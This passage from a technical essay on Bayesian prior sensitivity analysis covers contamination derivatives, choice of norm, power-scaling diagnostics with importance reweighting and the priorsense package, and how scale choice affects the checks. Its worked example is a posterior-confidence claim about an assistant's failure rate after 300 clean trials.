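The derivative depends on how well each prior predicted the trial results. Let *m* be the marginal likelihood under the original prior, meaning the probability of the observed results averaged over that prior, and let $m_q$ be the same quantity under *q*. Let *C* and $C_q$ be the posterior confidence under each prior alone. Bayes' rule gives the mixture's posterior confidence as

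$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,C + \varepsilon\,m_q\,C_q}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,m_q},$$

and differentiating at ε = 0 gives

$$C'(0) = \frac{m_q}{m}\,(C_q - C).$$

The derivative is large only when the alternative prior leads to a different conclusion and predicted the results well compared with the original. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, gives the general form of this expression for any posterior average. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) finds the same ratio of marginal likelihoods in the derivative of the posterior density.

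In the running example, suppose *q* puts all its probability on a single failure rate just above 0.01. The marginal likelihood of 300 clean trials is 1/301, or 0.33%, under the uniform prior and about $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, under *q*, which is 14.8 times as high. Confidence in the claim is zero under *q*, so the derivative is 14.8 × (0 − 0.951), or about −14.0 per unit of contaminated share. Moving 0.1% of the prior's probability to this point would lower posterior confidence by about 1.4 percentage points, and moving only 0.01% would make the claim fail.

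The table repeats the calculation for contamination concentrated at other failure rates.

| Failure rate at which *q* is concentrated | $m_q/m$ | $C_q - C$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 | +0.049 | +14.6 |
| 0.5% | 66.9 | +0.049 | +3.2 |
| Just below 1% | 14.8 | +0.049 | +0.7 |
| Just above 1% | 14.8 | −0.951 | −14.0 |
| 2% | 0.70 | −0.951 | −0.67 |
| 5% | 0.00006 | −0.951 | −0.00006 |

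The derivative jumps from +0.7 to −14.0 as the contamination crosses the limit, although no feasible test could distinguish a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it. The jump occurs because the result depends on which side of the pass mark *p* falls. The effect quickly disappears as the contamination moves further above the limit. For example, a reviewer's suspicion of a 5% failure rate barely affects the result, because 300 clean trials would be extremely unlikely at that rate.

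The influence function gives these derivatives as a function of where the added probability sits. The derivative for any other contaminating prior is the average of the influence function over that prior. For instance, if the contamination is spread evenly between 1% and 2%, the derivative is −4.4.

Existing draws can be used here too. The function *s* becomes *q*(*p*)/π₀(*p*) − 1, and the posterior average of *q*/π₀ is the ratio of marginal likelihoods. *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* (2026) similarly reuses draws to calculate a marginal likelihood under a new prior, and needs only the new prior's density at each draw. Reusing draws works less well when the new prior differs a lot from the old one. *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2016) warns that the estimate may have infinite variance if *q* has heavier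 tails than the original prior. A few draws with very large ratios could then dominate the estimate.

The slope also can't stay at −14 for long, since posterior confidence can fall by at most 0.951. In the same 2016 work, Giordano and colleagues show that replacing the whole prior changes the result by exactly the initial slope times $m/m_q$, which here is −14.0 divided by 14.8, or −0.951. When they simulated a model whose prior conflicted with its data, the result changed very steeply at first and levelled off while the contaminated share was still only slightly above zero.

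### Why one prior has derivatives of −0.094 and −14

The two derivatives differ by a factor of about 150, yet both are correct for the same prior and the same trials. They differ partly because a unit of *a* is a whole pseudo-failure, while a unit of contaminated share is the whole prior. They also measure different changes to the prior. Increasing *a* tilts the density smoothly away from zero, whereas the contamination adds probability at the point where it weakens the claim most.

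Even with the same alternative prior, the way the analyst combines the two priors matters. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, study linear contamination alongside geometric contamination, which multiplies powers of the densities instead of averaging them:

$$\pi_\varepsilon(p) \propto \pi_0(p)^{1-\varepsilon}\,q(p)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Power-scaling, which raises a single density to a power near 1, is a related operation.

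If the starting prior is uniform and *q* is Beta(2, 1), with density 2*p*, the geometric mixture is proportional to $p^\varepsilon$, so it is Beta(1 + ε, 1). The derivative of posterior confidence at ε = 0 is therefore the −0.094 already found for *a*. The linear mixture has density 1 − ε + 2ε*p*. Its derivative is only −0.001, because clean trials are 151 times as probable under the uniform prior as under Beta(2, 1), which gives the added component very little weight in the posterior when ε is small. Both mixtures begin at the uniform prior and end at Beta(2, 1), where posterior confidence is 80.5%, but their initial derivatives differ by a factor of almost 100.

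It might seem fairer to ignore particular directions and report the steepest change in any direction for a prior change of a given size. This requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. Gustafson considers a family of them. If the analyst adds an amount *u*(*p*) to the prior density and then rescales the total to 1, the size of the addition is

$$\left(\int \left(\frac{u(p)}{\pi_0(p)}\right)^{r} \pi_0(p)\,dp\right)^{1/r},$$

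where *r* is at least 1. With *r* = 1, size is the total probability added, wherever it goes. As *r* increases, the formula penalizes additions concentrated in a narrow range. In the limit, *r* = ∞, size is the largest proportional increase in density at any point.

For the running example, the steepest changes in posterior confidence per unit of size are as follows.

| *r* | Steepest fall | Steepest rise |
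|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.0 | +14.6 |
| 2 | −0.57 | +0.60 |
| ∞ | −0.046 | +0.046 |

The worst addition differs by row. For *r* = 1, it is the concentration just above 0.01. For *r* = 2, it is a density that jumps up at 0.01 and then declines in proportion to the likelihood. For *r* = ∞, it raises the density by the same percentage everywhere above the limit. Gustafson found a similar pattern in a simple model of normally distributed data, where results for *r* = 1 were generally about ten times those for *r* = 2, which were about ten times those for *r* = ∞. A reported "worst-case local sensitivity" of 14 therefore means little unless the report also states the norm.

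### Worst directions when data accumulate

Some worst-direction measures even increase with the amount of data. Gustafson and Wasserman divide the distance the whole posterior moves by the distance the prior moves. They measure both distances by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For linear contamination in the worst direction, the ratio is the maximum likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood.

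In Gustafson and Wasserman's simplest example, the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and known variance 1, and the prior for the mean is also normal with variance 1. If the sample mean equals the prior mean, the measure is $\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 10 after 99 observations and 100 after 9,999. They prove that under standard conditions the measure grows at the rate $n^{k/2}$, where *k* is the number of unknown parameters. With four unknowns, doubling the data multiplies it by about four. The measure grows even though posteriors from different reasonable priors get closer together as data accumulate.

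Both facts can hold because the worst direction depends on the data. For a fixed alternative prior with a smooth density, the two posteriors converge as data accumulate, and the sensitivity goes to zero. The worst alternative, however, is a spike at whatever value best fits the observed data, which nobody could have chosen beforehand except by luck. With more data, the range of values that still fit narrows and the original prior gives it less probability, so the spike's advantage in predicting the results grows.

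Gustafson and Wasserman show that the measure diverges at the same rate even if the analyst rules out spikes by allowing only priors whose densities stay within a small factor of the original. This happens because the measure divides the change in the posterior by the change in the prior. A slight bump in the right narrow place barely changes the prior, but it changes the posterior by many times as much.

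*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) gives a compatible result, an upper bound on how far the posterior can move when the prior changes. In total variation distance, the posterior moves at most 2/*Z* times as far as the prior, where *Z* is the marginal likelihood. The bound loosens as the data become more informative and *Z* falls. In the running example *Z* is 1/301, so the posterior could in principle move up to 602 times as far as the prior.

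After *n* clean trials, Gustafson and Wasserman's measure is *n* + 1, because the likelihood is highest at *p* = 0, where it equals 1. The measure is 301 after 300 clean trials and 1,001 after 1,000. This growth is faster than their $\sqrt{n}$ rate for one unknown because the best-fitting value lies at the edge of the possible range, where their standard conditions don't hold. Between 300 and 1,000 clean trials, the worst derivative of posterior confidence, for contamination just above 0.01, shrinks from −14.0 to −0.04. The safety conclusion becomes far less sensitive to the prior, even though their measure, which is based on the whole posterior, more than triples.

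The general remedy is to restrict the changes considered or to measure their size differently. Gustafson and Wasserman recommend geometric contamination with normal distributions only, and a type of distance that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the normal example with a sample mean equal to the prior mean, the resulting measure falls from 0.167 after 5 observations to 0.010 after 100. With a sample mean of 4, far out in the tail of the prior, it falls from 3.774 to 0.313. As an analyst would want from a warning, the measure is high when the data conflict with the prior and falls as data accumulate.

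Gustafson keeps a broader class of changes but looks at a single posterior average and varies the norm. For the posterior mean of one parameter, the worst-direction sensitivity behaves like

$$n^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - k/r\right)},$$

so it shrinks with more data only if *r* is larger than the number of unknowns. With one unknown and *r* = 1 it never shrinks. With *r* = ∞ it shrinks, but in large samples it no longer depends on whether the data agree with the prior. Gustafson favours *r* = 2 for one-parameter problems because the result then depends on both, while conceding that this norm is harder to interpret than a contaminated share.

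Gustafson and Wasserman point out that too narrow a restriction may understate the sensitivity. In the running example, an analyst who allowed only changes to *b* would find almost no sensitivity.

### When a large value is an alarm

A large derivative is a reason to examine the direction of prior change that produced it. Giordano and colleagues separate sensitivity, which an analyst can calculate, from robustness, which takes judgement. To call a result robust, someone must decide how large a change in the prior is plausible and how large a change in the result would matter. If a safety claim requires 95% posterior confidence, the second decision is fairly easy, since a change matters if it moves confidence across that threshold. Deciding how large a change in the prior is plausible is harder. In their loan study, Giordano and colleagues found that adding prior probability on only one side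 of the posterior mean would strongly affect the result, but they thought it hard to imagine anyone holding such a prior.

The −14 in the running example is open to the same objection, since nobody believes that an assistant's failure rate is exactly 1.0001%. A better test replaces that spike with a belief someone might hold. A reviewer could reasonably suspect a failure rate between 1% and 2%, and the derivative for contamination spread evenly over that range is still −4.4. By the mixture formula, the claim fails once about 0.03% of the prior's probability moves to that range. Two people with the same information could easily differ by more than that, so the alarm is justified in this case.

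With 600 clean trials, the claim would fail only if at least about 17% of the prior probability moved to the same range. A reviewer could still hold such a prior, but would need a specific reason to be that suspicious.

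## How does power-scaling check a prior without refitting?

The earlier derivatives each required the analyst to choose a direction, such as extra pseudo-failures or added probability just above the limit. Power-scaling uses the same direction for every model. It strengthens or weakens the analyst's prior and estimates the effect from the existing posterior draws. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023) developed the check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* for people who fit models by MCMC, often with their software's default priors. Analysts rarely report how much their published results depend on the prior, and Kallioinen and colleagues suspect this is because the existing tools are hard to fit into ordinary work.

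### Strengthening and weakening a prior

To power-scale a prior, the analyst raises its density to a power α and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. A power above 1 exaggerates the differences between high and low density, which makes the prior more concentrated. A power below 1 flattens it. A normal prior keeps its mean, and its standard deviation is divided by √α. A beta prior stays a beta prior:

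$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\to\; \text{Beta}\big(\alpha(a-1)+1,\; \alpha(b-1)+1\big).$$

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), stays the same at every power, so the check needs some other prior to work on.

Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who believes, from earlier studies, that an event occurs about once in 1,000 cases. The researcher then sees no events in 100 observations of a new population. A Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a mean of 1 in 1,000, can represent this belief. It is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 998 trials with no events. After the 100 observations, the posterior is Beta(1, 1099), with a mean of 1/1100, or about 0.091%.

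With α = 2, the prior becomes Beta(1, 1997), as though the earlier studies had supplied 1,996 clean trials, and the posterior mean falls to 1/2098, or 0.048%. With α = 0.5, the prior becomes Beta(1, 500) and the posterior mean rises to 1/601, or 0.166%. The estimate is therefore 3.5 times as high under the weaker version of the prior as under the stronger one.

Raising the likelihood to a power α works like changing the amount of data. With α = 2, the 100 clean observations count as 200, and the posterior mean is 1/1200. With α = 0.5, they count as 50, and the mean is 1/1050. Doubling the data lowers the estimate by only 8%, while doubling the strength of the prior lowers it by 48%.

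A dependence this strong can determine whether a safety claim passes. If a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3% requires 95% posterior confidence, it passes under the original prior, which gives 96.3%. With the same 100 observations, it fails under the prior with α = 0.5, which gives 83.5%, and under a uniform prior, which gives only 26%.

### Reweighting the draws

The beta distribution gives these answers exactly. For a model with no such formula, the analyst can get them from the draws of a single fit. The original posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, $\pi(p)\,\mathcal{L}(p)$, and the new one is proportional to $\pi(p)^{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(p)$. In the ratio of the two, the likelihood cancels:

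$$w(p) = \frac{\pi(p)^{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(p)}{\pi(p)\,\mathcal{L}(p)} = \pi(p)^{\alpha-1}.$$

This ratio is the importance weight of a draw. The average of any function *g* under the new posterior is approximately the weighted average over the old draws,

$$E_\alpha[g] \approx \frac{\sum_i w(p_i)\,g(p_i)}{\sum_i w(p_i)}.$$

To power-scale the likelihood instead, the analyst uses $\mathcal{L}(p)^{\alpha-1}$ as the weight. The whole check then runs as follows.

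1. Fit the model once, and save the log prior and log likelihood at each posterior draw.
2. Choose values of α slightly below and above 1, and weight each draw by its prior density to the power α − 1.
3. Measure how far the weighted posterior has moved from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the likelihood in place of the prior.
5. Compare the two sensitivities to diagnose the cause.

In the rare-event case, the prior density is proportional to $(1-p)^{998}$. With α = 2, a draw at 0.1% gets about 7.4 times the weight of a draw at 0.3%, which lowers the average. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of draws, which can be estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this estimate, 4,000 draws are equivalent to about 3,100 equally weighted ones when α is 2, and about 1,200 when α is 0.5.

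The derivative at α = 1 needs no weights at all. It is the covariance identity again, with the log prior density as *s*(*p*):

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\log_2\alpha}E_\alpha[g]\right|_{\alpha=1} = \ln 2 \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(p), \ln\pi(p)\big).$$

Kallioinen and colleagues differentiate with respect to $\log_2\alpha$, so halving and doubling the power are equal steps in opposite directions. In the rare-event case, the posterior mean falls at a rate of 0.057 percentage points per doubling. Extending that slope over a full doubling gives a mean of 0.034%, well below the true 0.048%.

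### When the weights are unreliable

A few draws are most likely to dominate the estimate when α is below 1, because the weights are then largest where the prior density is lowest, and the fit may have produced few draws there. Kallioinen and colleagues limit this problem by keeping α close to 1, and they stabilize the weights with the method in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

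Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with less erratic values. From *S* draws, it takes the largest 0.2*S* or 3√*S* weights, whichever is fewer (189 for 4,000 draws). It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extreme values of a sample, to these weights, then replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight.

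The fit also produces a warning diagnostic. The generalized Pareto distribution has a shape parameter *k*, and a larger *k* means a heavier tail. Above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning when the estimate, written $\hat k$, exceeds

$$\min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} S},\; 0.7\right).$$

The threshold for *k* is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.7 above about 2,000. It can be higher than 0.5 because the smoothed estimate has finite variance even when the raw weights do not. Above 0.7, extra draws reduce the error too slowly to be practical. For plain importance sampling with *k* between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to $S^{k-1}$, where $S$ is the number of draws. Halving the error normally takes four times as many draws, but it takes ten times as many when *k* is 0.7 and about a thousand times as many when *k* is 0.9.

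For the rare-event case, *k* is exactly 998(1 − α)/1099 when α is below 1. At α = 0.5, *k* is 0.45, so the reweighted estimate is reliable. *k* reaches 0.7 when α is about 0.23, so an analyst who wanted to cut the prior to a fifth of its strength should not rely on reweighting alone. Vehtari and colleagues tested nearly the same problem, with two exponential distributions, and the smoothed weights always gave smaller errors than the raw ones.

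Vehtari and colleagues point out that in models with many unknowns, the weights can differ by several orders of magnitude, so a few draws dominate even though the variance is finite. The diagnostic can catch this because it is based on the weights in the actual sample.

If $\hat k$ is too high, the analyst can move the draws instead of discarding them, a method called moment matching. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation in Bayesian Two-Step Procedures* (2025) applies it when $\hat k$ reaches 0.7. The analyst calculates the weighted mean of the draws, shifts all the draws so that their unweighted mean equals it, and then recomputes the weights. The analyst can also rescale the draws to match the weighted variance. According to *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019), moment matching helps most when the original draws took a lot of computation to produce and came from a complicated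 distribution with no formula, as posterior draws from a large model do. The analyst must still evaluate the prior and likelihood at the shifted draws, but that usually takes much less computation than another fit.

### The distance and its 0.05 threshold

With the weighted draws, an analyst can follow any single result, such as the posterior mean or posterior confidence. To screen many unknowns automatically, Kallioinen and colleagues compare the whole posterior distribution of each one before and after scaling. They use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares cumulative probabilities. If *P* and *Q* are the two cumulative distribution functions, the divergence of *P* from *Q* is

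$$\mathrm{CJS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int P \log_2\!\frac{2P}{P+Q}\,dp + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\int (Q-P)\,dp,$$

and the distance is

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{CJS}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{CJS}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\int (P+Q)\,dp}}.$$

This measure is always between 0 and 1. Cumulative probabilities suit the method because the analyst can calculate them directly from the weighted draws, whereas estimating a density would require smoothing. The formula gives a different result if every value changes sign, so Kallioinen and colleagues calculate it with the original and reversed signs and keep the larger result.

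Their sensitivity measure is the rate at which this distance grows as α moves away from 1. They average the two directions, using steps of 1%:

$$D = \frac{d(P_1, P_{1/1.01}) + d(P_1, P_{1.01})}{2\log_2 1.01},$$

where $P_\alpha$ is the posterior's cumulative distribution function at power α. They treat a *D* of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. The number comes from their own experiments, and they describe it as a guide that users can adjust. For a normal posterior, it corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations, or a change of about 30% in the standard deviation, when α changes by a factor of two.

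A failure rate after a clean run rarely has a normal posterior. With a Beta(1, *b*) prior and *n* clean trials, the posterior is close to an exponential distribution, highest at zero with a long right tail. Putting that shape into the formula gives

$$D_{\text{prior}} \approx 0.42\,\frac{b-1}{b+n}, \qquad D_{\text{likelihood}} \approx 0.42\,\frac{n}{b+n}.$$

So *D* for each source is proportional to the share of the clean trials, real or imagined, that it contributes. *D* reaches 0.05 when that share is about 12%, and the posterior mean then changes at a rate of about 8% per doubling of α. That is only 0.08 of this posterior's standard deviation, so the threshold is considerably stricter here than the normal comparison suggests.

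In the rare-event case, *D* is about 0.38 for the prior and 0.04 for the likelihood, so the check detects by a wide margin that the estimate depends on the prior.

### Reading the two sensitivities together

Prior sensitivity alone does not explain why a posterior depends on its prior. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore combine it with likelihood sensitivity.

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
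|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate and the prior has little influence |
| High | High | Possible prior-data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are uninformative relative to the prior |

Prior-data conflict means that the prior and the data favour different values and neither is strong enough to override the other. If both sensitivities are low, Kallioinen and colleagues expect the model to show problems during fitting, and they don't pursue that case. They predict the diagnosis in the last row for the rare-event example.

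The table below shows the effect of power-scaling two of the earlier priors in the running example of 300 trials without a failure. It gives the posterior mean at each power. The middle row is easy to misread when no failures have occurred.

| Prior | Component scaled | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | Prior | 0.50% | 0.66% | 0.98% | 0.19 |
| Beta(2, 2) | Likelihood | 1.30% | 0.66% | 0.33% | 0.44 |
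| Beta(1, 99) | Prior | 0.28% | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.10 |
| Beta(1, 99) | Likelihood | 0.40% | 0.25% | 0.14% | 0.31 |

All four values of *D* exceed 0.05, so both priors are diagnosed with possible conflict, but only Beta(2, 2) actually conflicts with the data. It is centred on a failure rate of one half, so strengthening it raises the estimate, while strengthening the data lowers it. Beta(1, 99) favours low failure rates, so strengthening either the prior or the data lowers the estimate. The two agree, and the posterior is sensitive to both because each contributes a good share of the evidence. By the formulas above, any Beta(1, *b*) prior that supplies between about 12% and 88% of the clean trials will get the same diagnosis.

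An analyst can tell the two situations apart by plotting the posterior mean against α for each component. Kallioinen and colleagues treat two lines that slope in opposite directions, forming an X, as the sign of conflict. For a safety claim, plotting posterior confidence also helps. Under Beta(1, 99), lowering the prior's α from 1 to 0.5 reduces confidence from 98.2% to 97.0%, so the claim still passes.

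### Evidence from simulations and real data

Kallioinen and colleagues tested the check in two simulations, one for each cause of prior sensitivity. In both, the fitted model had the correct form, so any warning had to come from the particular data or the prior.

The simulation of uninformative data used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other measurements. It generated 1,000 data sets of 25 observations, with two predictors, each with a true coefficient of 1. The priors were normal with mean 0, and standard deviations of 10 for the intercept and 2.5 for the coefficients. In a sample this small, the predictors sometimes divide the "yes" outcomes from the "no" outcomes perfectly. Statisticians call this complete separation, and the data then set no upper limit on the strength of the relationship. A run with no failures is the simplest case, since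 there is only one kind of outcome.

For each data set, they counted how many observations they would have to remove to produce complete separation. Prior sensitivity was high when this count was at or near zero, and low when the data were far from separable. The sensitivity measure therefore varied with how informative the outcomes were, even though every data set was the same size.

The simulation of conflict used 100 generated data sets of 25 observations with four predictors, each with a true coefficient of 0.25. The first two predictors were then divided by a factor *c* of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. This changes only their units of measurement, but it multiplies their true coefficients by *c*. Every coefficient kept the same normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a larger *c* put the first two true coefficients further from the prior mean.

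Prior sensitivity for those two coefficients rose with *c*, while the other two showed no sensitivity to the prior. At *c* = 4, likelihood sensitivity fell because the prior had begun to dominate the data. A severe conflict between the prior and the data can therefore begin to look like uninformative data. The published results for both simulations are averages over many data sets, so they do not show how often the 0.05 threshold would miss a problem or raise a false alarm in a single analysis.

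Kallioinen and colleagues also applied the check to real data, using a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements. They gave every coefficient the same prior, and the check flagged only the one for wrist circumference, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less in size than waists, so a prior that was weak for the other coefficients was strong for this one. After they rescaled the priors to the data, the prior sensitivity fell to 0.00 and the estimated coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86. They changed the prior because its strength was unintentional, and they warn against adjusting priors just to make warnings disappear.

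Another model used six measurements to tell 100 genuine Swiss banknotes from 100 counterfeits. The measurements separated the two groups completely. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and four had a likelihood sensitivity below 0.05. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that some prior sensitivity will remain in this model whatever prior the analyst chooses.

In another example, Kallioinen and colleagues compared the warnings with predictive accuracy. They modelled crime rates in 47 US states with two priors for $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains. Both priors have a mean of 0.3, but Beta(3, 7) is much stronger than Beta(0.45, 1.05). The check gave a prior sensitivity of 0.17 for the stronger prior and 0.02 for the weaker one. Switching to the weaker prior raised the median estimate of $R^2$ from 0.42 to 0.72, and the model then predicted held-out states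 better.

A developer who has seen no failures can't confirm a prior by how well it predicts held-out trials, because the prior that gives the lowest estimated failure rate will always predict failure-free trials best.

### Software

The check is available in the R package *priorsense* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2026). As of July 2026, the package works directly with models fitted in Stan, brms, JAGS and NIMBLE, and with posterior draws from other sources. The analyst must have saved the log prior and log likelihood for each draw. brms does this by default, and users of the other three can add it to their model code.

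The main function, `powerscale_sensitivity()`, returns the prior and likelihood sensitivities of each unknown. Three plotting functions show how densities, cumulative probabilities and summaries such as the mean change with α. According to the priorsense guide, the plots mark estimates with a high $\hat k$. An analyst can find the effect on a safety claim by adding up the normalized weights of the draws from `powerscale_sequence()` that fall below the limit. The sum is the posterior confidence in the claim under the scaled prior.

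*Package {priorsense}* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2026), the manual for version 1.4.0, released in September 2026, lists the sensitivity function's defaults as powers of 0.99 and 1.01 and the 0.05 threshold. Moment matching is off unless the user requests it. When on, it starts once $\hat k$ passes 0.5, which is below the 0.7 at which Vehtari and colleagues would warn when the sample is large.

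Python users can run the same diagnostic in ArviZ, a library for checking Bayesian models. Its `psens` function scales the prior by default and the likelihood on request, in steps of 1%. Another R package, adjustr, lets users specify alternative models by hand, which suits a reviewer who has a particular prior in mind.

Neural networks offer another way to avoid refitting. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes a method that trains a network on simulated data, with the version of the model that produced each simulation as an input. Once trained, the network can estimate the posterior under different priors almost instantly. Training takes computation up front, so the method makes most sense for an analyst who expects to compare many priors or analyse many data sets.

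## When does a local check give the wrong impression?

Kallioinen and colleagues describe the purpose of the R package *priorsense* as finding out whether the posterior is likely to change meaningfully when the prior changes slightly. A safety reviewer, however, wants to know whether any prior that a reasonable person might hold would reverse the conclusion. A local check can find no sensitivity even though such a prior exists, and it can also flag sensitivity when the conclusion is secure. The running example is simple enough for the local results to be compared with exact refits.

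### A uniform prior has zero sensitivity

Power-scaling leaves the uniform prior unchanged, because its density is 1 at every failure rate and 1 raised to any power is 1. In the running example, every draw therefore keeps the same weight. The sensitivity *D* is exactly 0 for the prior and about 0.42 for the likelihood. An analyst would normally conclude from these two values that the data dominate and the prior hardly matters.

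A *D* of zero shows only that one particular kind of change to the prior has no effect, but other changes can still affect this claim. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(2, 2) lowers confidence from 95.1% to 80.7%, and adding just a tenth of a pseudo-failure makes the claim fail.

Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that power-scaling does not affect flat priors. They also warn that a model may still be sensitive to other changes when the check detects no sensitivity. In their body-fat model, they replaced the flat priors that brms had given the regression coefficients by default with normal priors before running the check. If an analyst had kept the defaults, power-scaling would not have changed the priors on those coefficients.

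The check works with a prior that isn't flat, but the result then describes that prior instead of the uniform one. In the running example, the choice of prior also determines whether the claim passes, since it fails under Beta(2, 2) and passes under Beta(1, 99). Alternatively, the analyst can keep the uniform prior and use the same draws to calculate the effect of adding pseudo-failures, which is the derivative of −0.094 found earlier. But someone has to think of adding pseudo-failures, and power-scaling was appealing partly because nobody had to choose a direction in which to change the prior.

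### The same prior in log-odds

Many models of yes-or-no outcomes, including logistic regression, use the log-odds θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of *p*. A belief that is uniform in *p* has the standard logistic density, *p*(1 − *p*), in θ. Both describe the same belief and give the same 95.1%, but power-scaling changes the logistic density because it is not flat.

To see the effect, raise the density to the power α and convert back to *p* by multiplying by dθ/d*p*, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)):

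$$[p(1-p)]^{\alpha} \times \frac{1}{p(1-p)} = p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}.$$

When the model is written in log-odds, raising the uniform prior to the power α gives Beta(α, α). Doubling the power gives Beta(2, 2), and the claim fails at 80.7%. Halving it gives the Jeffreys prior, and the claim passes at 98.6%. The prior therefore decides the result, but an analyst who writes the same model in terms of *p* will find no prior sensitivity.

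Power-scaling a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior in log-odds multiplies the pseudo-counts *a* and *b* by α, giving Beta(α*a*, α*b*). In *p*, it multiplies *a* − 1 and *b* − 1 by α instead. The table gives posterior confidence in the running example for three priors on both scales.

| Prior | Scale | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | *p* | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Uniform | log-odds | 98.6% | 95.1% | 80.7% |
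| Jeffreys | *p* | 97.2% | 98.6% | undefined |
| Jeffreys | log-odds | 99.5% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Beta(1, 99) | *p* | 97.0% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Beta(1, 99) | log-odds | 99.2% | 98.2% | 96.0% |

For Beta(1, 99), even the direction of the effect depends on the scale. Doubling the power in *p* adds 98 pseudo-successes, which raises confidence. Doubling it in log-odds lowers confidence, because it adds one pseudo-failure, which outweighs the 99 pseudo-successes it also adds.

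The check's result depends on the scale because raising a prior to a power below 1 moves it towards the flat density on whichever scale the analyst uses. That density is the uniform prior on the *p* scale and the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), on the log-odds scale. "Weakening the prior" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides which prior counts as the weakest, and statisticians have never agreed on that.

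Gustafson avoids the problem by requiring that the size of a prior change stay the same under any one-to-one change of scale. His measure of size divides the added density by the original density. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the derivative of −14.0 for contamination just above 1% is the same in *p* and in log-odds. *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis* (2015) adopts this measure because it doesn't depend on the scale. Geometric contamination with a named alternative prior doesn't depend on the scale either, since its two densities are also multiplied by the same factor.

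These methods remove the dependence on scale, but the analyst still has to name an alternative prior or choose a norm. In the running example, the steepest fall ranged from −0.046 to −14.0 depending on the norm. A global measure can still depend on the scale. Odnoblyudova and colleagues propose one that compares the slopes of log densities, and they acknowledge that it does. They suggest using the same scale as the MCMC software, although they found other choices preferable in some of their experiments.

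### What power-scaling leaves fixed

Power-scaling a Beta(1, *b*) prior in *p* leaves its first parameter, the number of pseudo-failures, at 1, because α(1 − 1) + 1 = 1 for any α. The check therefore varies only the number of pseudo-successes, even though the result after a run with no failures depends far more on the number of pseudo-failures.

The Beta(1, 99) prior shows how this can mislead, because the claim passes at every power α but would fail if a little over half a pseudo-failure were added to the prior. As α falls towards zero, the prior approaches the uniform prior, under which the claim still passes with 95.1% confidence, so a plot of posterior confidence against α would make the conclusion look safe. Adding one full pseudo-failure gives Beta(2, 99) and lowers confidence from 98.2% to 91.0%.

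Kallioinen and colleagues recognise the general limitation that power-scaling cannot move a distribution without also changing its other features. They suggest adding exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by an exponential function and can shift the mean. Multiplying by $e^{t \ln p} = p^t$ is the same as adding *t* pseudo-failures, so this kind of tilting would fill this gap for a beta prior. For other models, the analyst would have to work out which tilt corresponds to a reviewer's doubt.

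Power-scaling also never restores failure rates that the prior excluded, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero. Suppose a developer uses a uniform prior from 0 to 0.0105 because no earlier version of the assistant had a higher failure rate. This prior puts 95.2% of its probability below 0.01, so the claim passes before any trials are run. After 300 clean trials, confidence is 99.3%. The prior is flat wherever it is not zero, so scaling it in *p* again gives a *D* of zero.

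Kallioinen and colleagues count it as an advantage that scaled priors cover the same range as the original, since they then probably reflect similar assumptions. This makes sense for finding priors that someone specified by accident, but the developer in this example chose the range deliberately, and most of the support for the claim comes from that choice.

Contamination can put probability back in the excluded range, but none of the existing draws lie there, so the analyst has to calculate separately how well the added component predicts the trials. The result may also look reassuring only because the restricted prior predicts a clean run much better than the full uniform prior does, which leaves a small contamination with little influence. To make this claim fail, a reviewer would have to move about 47% of the restricted prior's probability to rates between 1% and 2%, compared with about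 0.03% for the full prior. In general, a small contamination reveals less when the original prior is more confident. The global measure of Odnoblyudova and colleagues has a similar gap. It requires every candidate prior to cover the same range, because it compares how quickly densities change rather than how much probability lies in each region.

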